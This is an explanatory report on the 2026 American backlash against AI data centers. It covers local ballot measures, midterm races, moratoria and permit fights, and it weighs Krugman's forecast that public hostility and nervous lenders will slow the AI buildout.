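Americans have both told pollsters they dislike data centers and acted on that dislike. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 of the results went against development. But the measures were about data centers rather than AI itself, and many local opponents were angrier about secret deals than about the technology. By early December, the opposition had made data centers harder to build in many places, but there was little sign that it had slowed the overall buildout.

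### Why towns fought data centers

Jasmine Sun, an independent journalist who covers the AI industry from San Francisco, spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan in the summer of 2026, talking to people in towns that were fighting data centers. In *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, Silver (2026) interviewed her about the trip. She found people furious with their mayors and councils, who they thought had sold out to technology companies, rather than angry that AI might take their jobs, as she had expected. They said very little about AI itself unless she asked, and they usually described ChatGPT as fine but not always useful.

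Secrecy caused much of this anger. Nondisclosure agreements kept towns competing for a project from comparing offers, and kept farmers from finding out who wanted their land and asking for more money. When rumors spread on Facebook, officials who had signed couldn't correct them. Even supporters of data centers told Sun they regretted the agreements, and Microsoft has stopped using them.

Saline, Michigan, has fewer than 3,000 people and a part-time township board. The board voted 4–1 against a data center for Stargate, OpenAI's building program, but the developer sued and the township had to accept it. A resident could resent this outcome without having any opinion about AI.

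In *No data centers in my backyard*, Sun gives four causes for the revolt against data centers: the nuisance of the buildings, residents' lack of a say, weak benefits, and a national distrust of companies and government. The complaint about weak benefits is close to Krugman's argument. Several activists told her that they weren't against technology, but that "an email-writing widget" wasn't worth having a data center nearby. Sun told Silver that people will put up with a car factory because it employs thousands and makes something they need, but they aren't sure who a data center is for. She also agrees with Krugman about oligarchs, and concludes that the revolt is more about populism than about AI.

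People who benefited from data centers liked them, which fits Krugman's argument. Construction unions were enthusiastic, and one union leader told Sun that sites were competing for workers by paying an extra $100 a day in cash.

But promises of benefits often made other residents more suspicious. Many didn't believe that the jobs or tax payments would ever arrive, and some suspected that a bigger offer was a bribe. Garimella (2026) also says in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* that people see larger incentives as a red flag. This is a problem for Krugman's explanation, because if people lacked only benefits, companies could win them over by offering more. In surveys, most opponents did name a price for their support, but they weren't dealing with a real developer they distrusted.

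Some of these places had fought other projects before. Talking Points Memo's *The backstory of the data center backlash* quotes a reader who has spent more than two years attending township meetings in Michigan for a book. The reader found that similar rural communities had already been resisting wind and solar farms. This earlier resistance looks like ordinary NIMBYism, but it also fits Krugman's complaint about missing benefits, since a solar farm employs few people once it is running. It suggests that hostility to AI did not start these fights.

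Teachers in Madison, Wisconsin, told Sun that the fights over data centers had made students who were mildly negative about AI much more hostile to it. Their account supports Krugman's view that opposition to data centers turned into hostility to AI, but it is based on a few teachers' impressions of teenagers in one city, and surveys have found little sign of this change among adults. Sun also chose places where people were already fighting data centers, so her interviews are better evidence of what motivates opponents than of how many Americans share their views.

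### The ballot measures

Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, attributes the total of 40 out of 41 to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. The Ohio towns of Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit would keep out a typical AI campus, which may use 200 megawatts, but would allow a small data center for a hospital or a bank.

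These votes are stronger evidence than poll answers because a town that bans data centers may lose tax revenue and construction work. But voters who never believed in those benefits wouldn't have thought they were giving up much.

The 41 places are not typical of the country. Residents and councils usually put a data center question on the ballot after a developer has shown interest or a dispute has begun, while a town that welcomes data centers has little reason to hold a vote. A simple count of measures also treats a narrow win the same as a landslide. The results show that opponents usually win where people are fighting over the issue, but not what share of Americans would vote the same way.

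The ballot measures are even weaker evidence of what voters think of AI. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which tracked the results, included only measures directly about data centers, such as bans, size limits and zoning changes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could vote for a ban because the chatbot would work just as well from a data center in another state, while someone who is afraid of AI could vote against one because the town needs the money.

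Still, some of the votes may have been the kind of protest against AI that Vox described, though the results can't show how many voters had this motive. In Talking Points Memo's *It’s the AI Economy … We’re Just Living In It*, Josh Marshall argues that much of the anxiety about data centers is really about oligarchy. He thinks refusing a data center is so attractive because it is the only case in which democratic government can say no. Garimella similarly writes that ordinary people now control land and permits that the largest technology companies need.

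News reports mostly describe more practical motives. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. People gave similar reasons in surveys earlier in the year.

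### The races for office

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. According to *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026), they also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, with candidates who had taken a hard line on data centers. Jassem (2026) calculates in *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* that the states where governorships changed hands have 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity.

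Data centers were prominent in several races:

- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted after calling him "the face of data centers".
- In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darlene Graham, who had received $4.5 million from AI donors. Andrews's ads accused Graham of caring more about promoting data centers than about the cost of living.
- In Texas, Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat to win the post of agriculture commissioner since 1986. Tucker said his promise to fight data centers was critical, because ranchers everywhere were worried about their water.
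- In Michigan's 7th congressional district, William Lawrence won the Democratic primary against two more moderate candidates. He took up the issue because voters kept raising it, according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026).

Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, from skeptic to booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time the article came out, 13 were boosters. The article also says that 60 percent of the defeated Republican senators were boosters, but it counts two out of five, which is 40 percent.

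These figures don't show that anyone lost a seat because they supported AI. Republicans did badly everywhere, and Newsweek found that they favored data centers much more than Democrats did. Showing an effect would require evidence that Republicans who supported AI lost more often than other Republicans in equally close races.

Data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters, the Associated Press reports. Sun had expected this in August, when she told Silver that people vote on a data center when someone wants to build one in their town, and that elsewhere the issue would mainly add to anger about prices and corruption. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, gave Newsweek a similar account of the result, saying voters saw developers getting tax breaks while their own electricity bills went up.

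Opposing data centers wasn't always enough to win. Francesca Hong was the only Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin who supported a moratorium. Silver says she led by 22 points in the polls and lost by one. Sun heard a theory that her rivals avoided the position because they didn't want to alienate the construction unions.

Krugman had argued that politicians couldn't defend the AI buildout by promising jobs. Trump tried to in August, saying that if he were a mayor or governor he would want a data center because "the jobs are enormous" (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). Some Republicans were already moving the other way. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

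In September Krugman expected that AI's unpopularity would be hard to separate from the Republicans' other troubles, and it was. The ballot measures support Christopher Caldwell's article, which Krugman cited, on how unpopular data centers are, at least in the places that voted on them. The races for office are much weaker evidence because voters were also choosing between parties.

### Moratoria and refused permits

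Many local governments had acted before November by passing moratoria, which are temporary bans on new projects, often meant to give officials time to write rules. Local governments passed 173 moratoria on data centers in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson (2026) in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* lists at least 20 Ohio municipalities with moratoria, including Dayton.

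Developers don't always accept a refusal. The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing the village of Lordstown, Ohio, saying that the village changed its rules after receiving the plans. After what happened in Saline, a small town might reasonably worry about whether it can afford to refuse a developer.

State bans are harder to get around. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centers in July 2026. Texas announced a narrower pause in August, which Sun describes as mostly a demand for better standards. But she says it unsettled people in the industry more, because they had assumed they could always build in Texas. Noahpinion similarly argues that a ban in New York alone would just move construction to Texas, while bans in nearly every state could seriously damage the economy.

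In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border. Krugman reports in his October 29 column that regulators repeatedly refused permits for the gas pipeline needed to power it. He links to a September Bloomberg report that Oracle had cited force majeure, a contract term that excuses a company when events outside its control keep it from meeting its obligations. According to Levy, an environmental group was also challenging the state's approval of water wells for the complex.

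At the end of October, Krugman still considered both the moratorium and the pipeline refusals obstacles. Companies that are refused a pipeline can apply again or find another source of power, so a refusal doesn't cancel a data center. But the delay can be expensive if they have borrowed to build the data center and can't yet earn anything from it.

### Krugman's prediction of a slowdown

In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) predicts that the buildout Van Nieuwerburgh projects "will not happen". He thinks nervous lenders and a hostile public will force companies to postpone or cancel many announced projects. He expects this to slow AI investment greatly, though probably not to stop it completely.

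The AI buildout now depends heavily on borrowing, and Krugman argues that lenders have begun to doubt that AI will make enough money to repay them. He thinks cheap Chinese models are the most obvious reason, because they are good enough for many customers.

As evidence, Krugman cites the price of credit default swaps, which are a kind of insurance on loans. A lender pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Suppose a bank insures a $10 million loan for 3 percent, or $300,000 a year. If lenders usually recover 40 percent of their money after a default, the seller would have to pay out $6 million. The seller breaks even if the chance of default is $300,000 divided by $6 million, or 5 percent a year. In general:

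chance of default each year ≈ spread / (1 − share recovered)

Krugman writes that spreads had soared for several AI companies since the summer. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had by far the highest, and Oracle was also showing strain. This is good evidence that lenders were worried about those companies. But the formula overstates the chance of default, because sellers also want to be paid for taking a risk. Banks that have lent a lot to one company can also push up the price by buying insurance at the same time. And high spreads for CoreWeave don't mean that Google or Microsoft would have trouble borrowing.

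Local opposition had blocked or delayed some data center projects well before Krugman's column. Data Center Watch counted 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. In August, Levy reported that five of the biggest technology companies still expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers during the year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because companies spend the money for a large project over several years.

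Lenders and builders hadn't pulled back by then either. In August, Crosman (2026) found in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* that local opposition was changing how the big banks managed risk but wasn't slowing them down. Davis and Olson reported two days after Krugman's prediction that the buildout was still surging. Construction firms of the kind that build data centers were still adding jobs in November.

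After the election, forecasters mostly expected delays and higher costs. On November 4, JPMorgan said the results would not significantly change AI spending plans in the near term and that the real effects might begin in 2028, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通：美国数据中心建设或放缓 风险料从2028年起显现* (2026). JPMorgan strategist Stephanie Aliaga wrote that the buildout had been on the ballot "and it lost". She expected longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays, but noted that earlier attempts to slow the buildout had been temporary or had struggled to advance. JPMorgan is one of the biggest lenders to data centers, so it has a reason to reassure investors.

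Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What's Next For Data Centers After Midterm Setbacks?* also expected slower development but thought companies would still make deals, perhaps on better terms for towns. Stricter rules might even help the industry. *Data center development in flux after midterm election results* (Owens, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks making data centers pay their own utility costs and limiting their use of clean water would reduce local opposition. Turner Lee and West (2026), two Brookings researchers, said in *How the 2026 midterms could reshape data center policy* that the results could lead to policy changes for the whole technology sector.

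Five weeks is too short for any of this to refute Krugman. A moratorium usually stops new projects but not existing ones, and Sun says a data center can take about four years to come online. Companies could therefore keep spending at a record rate for some time after towns stopped approving new sites. That would fit JPMorgan's date of 2028.

Krugman's prediction is also hard to test, because he gives no date and doesn't say how large a slowdown would count. Companies rarely build everything they announce, so some cancellations would happen even without angry voters or worried lenders. A better test than counting cancellations would be whether total spending falls well below Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, and whether it falls most in the places that restricted data centers and at the companies that depend most on debt.

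### Whether a slowdown would help the economy

Krugman thinks a slowdown would be "a very good outcome". He expects much of the planned investment to lose money, so angry locals and frightened lenders might reduce investors' losses by limiting what companies spend before investors realize this. A bubble that deflates slowly would also do less harm to everyone else than one that bursts.

Smith agrees that some limits on AI would be good in the long run. He thinks people can keep earning a living even if AI becomes better than they are at every job, because computing power will be scarce and its owners will use it where it is most valuable. But AI and people both need energy, and he worries that AI companies could bid up the price until ordinary people can't afford it. Reserving some energy and other resources for people would prevent that.

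But he fears that bans would hurt growth, jobs and retirement savings in the short run. Brookings also warned before the election that more moratoria could cause serious problems for the digital economy. Furman's simulation shows no recession even if the buildout ends, which suggests that these warnings are too strong.

Krugman wants the buildout to slow down, while Smith worries most about it stopping, so they are partly talking about different things. If companies cut back over several years, interest rates could fall and builders could move to housing and other projects. But if companies stopped within a few months, many electricians and suppliers would lose work before anything replaced it.

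Krugman hopes the AI buildout will slow gradually, but he gives little reason to expect that. He compares lenders to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls when he looks down, which suggests a sudden collapse in lending. Local opposition would probably work more slowly, because it mostly affects projects that companies haven't started. So his hope is fairly plausible if public hostility is what slows the buildout, but lenders could cause the crash he wants to avoid if they pull back first.
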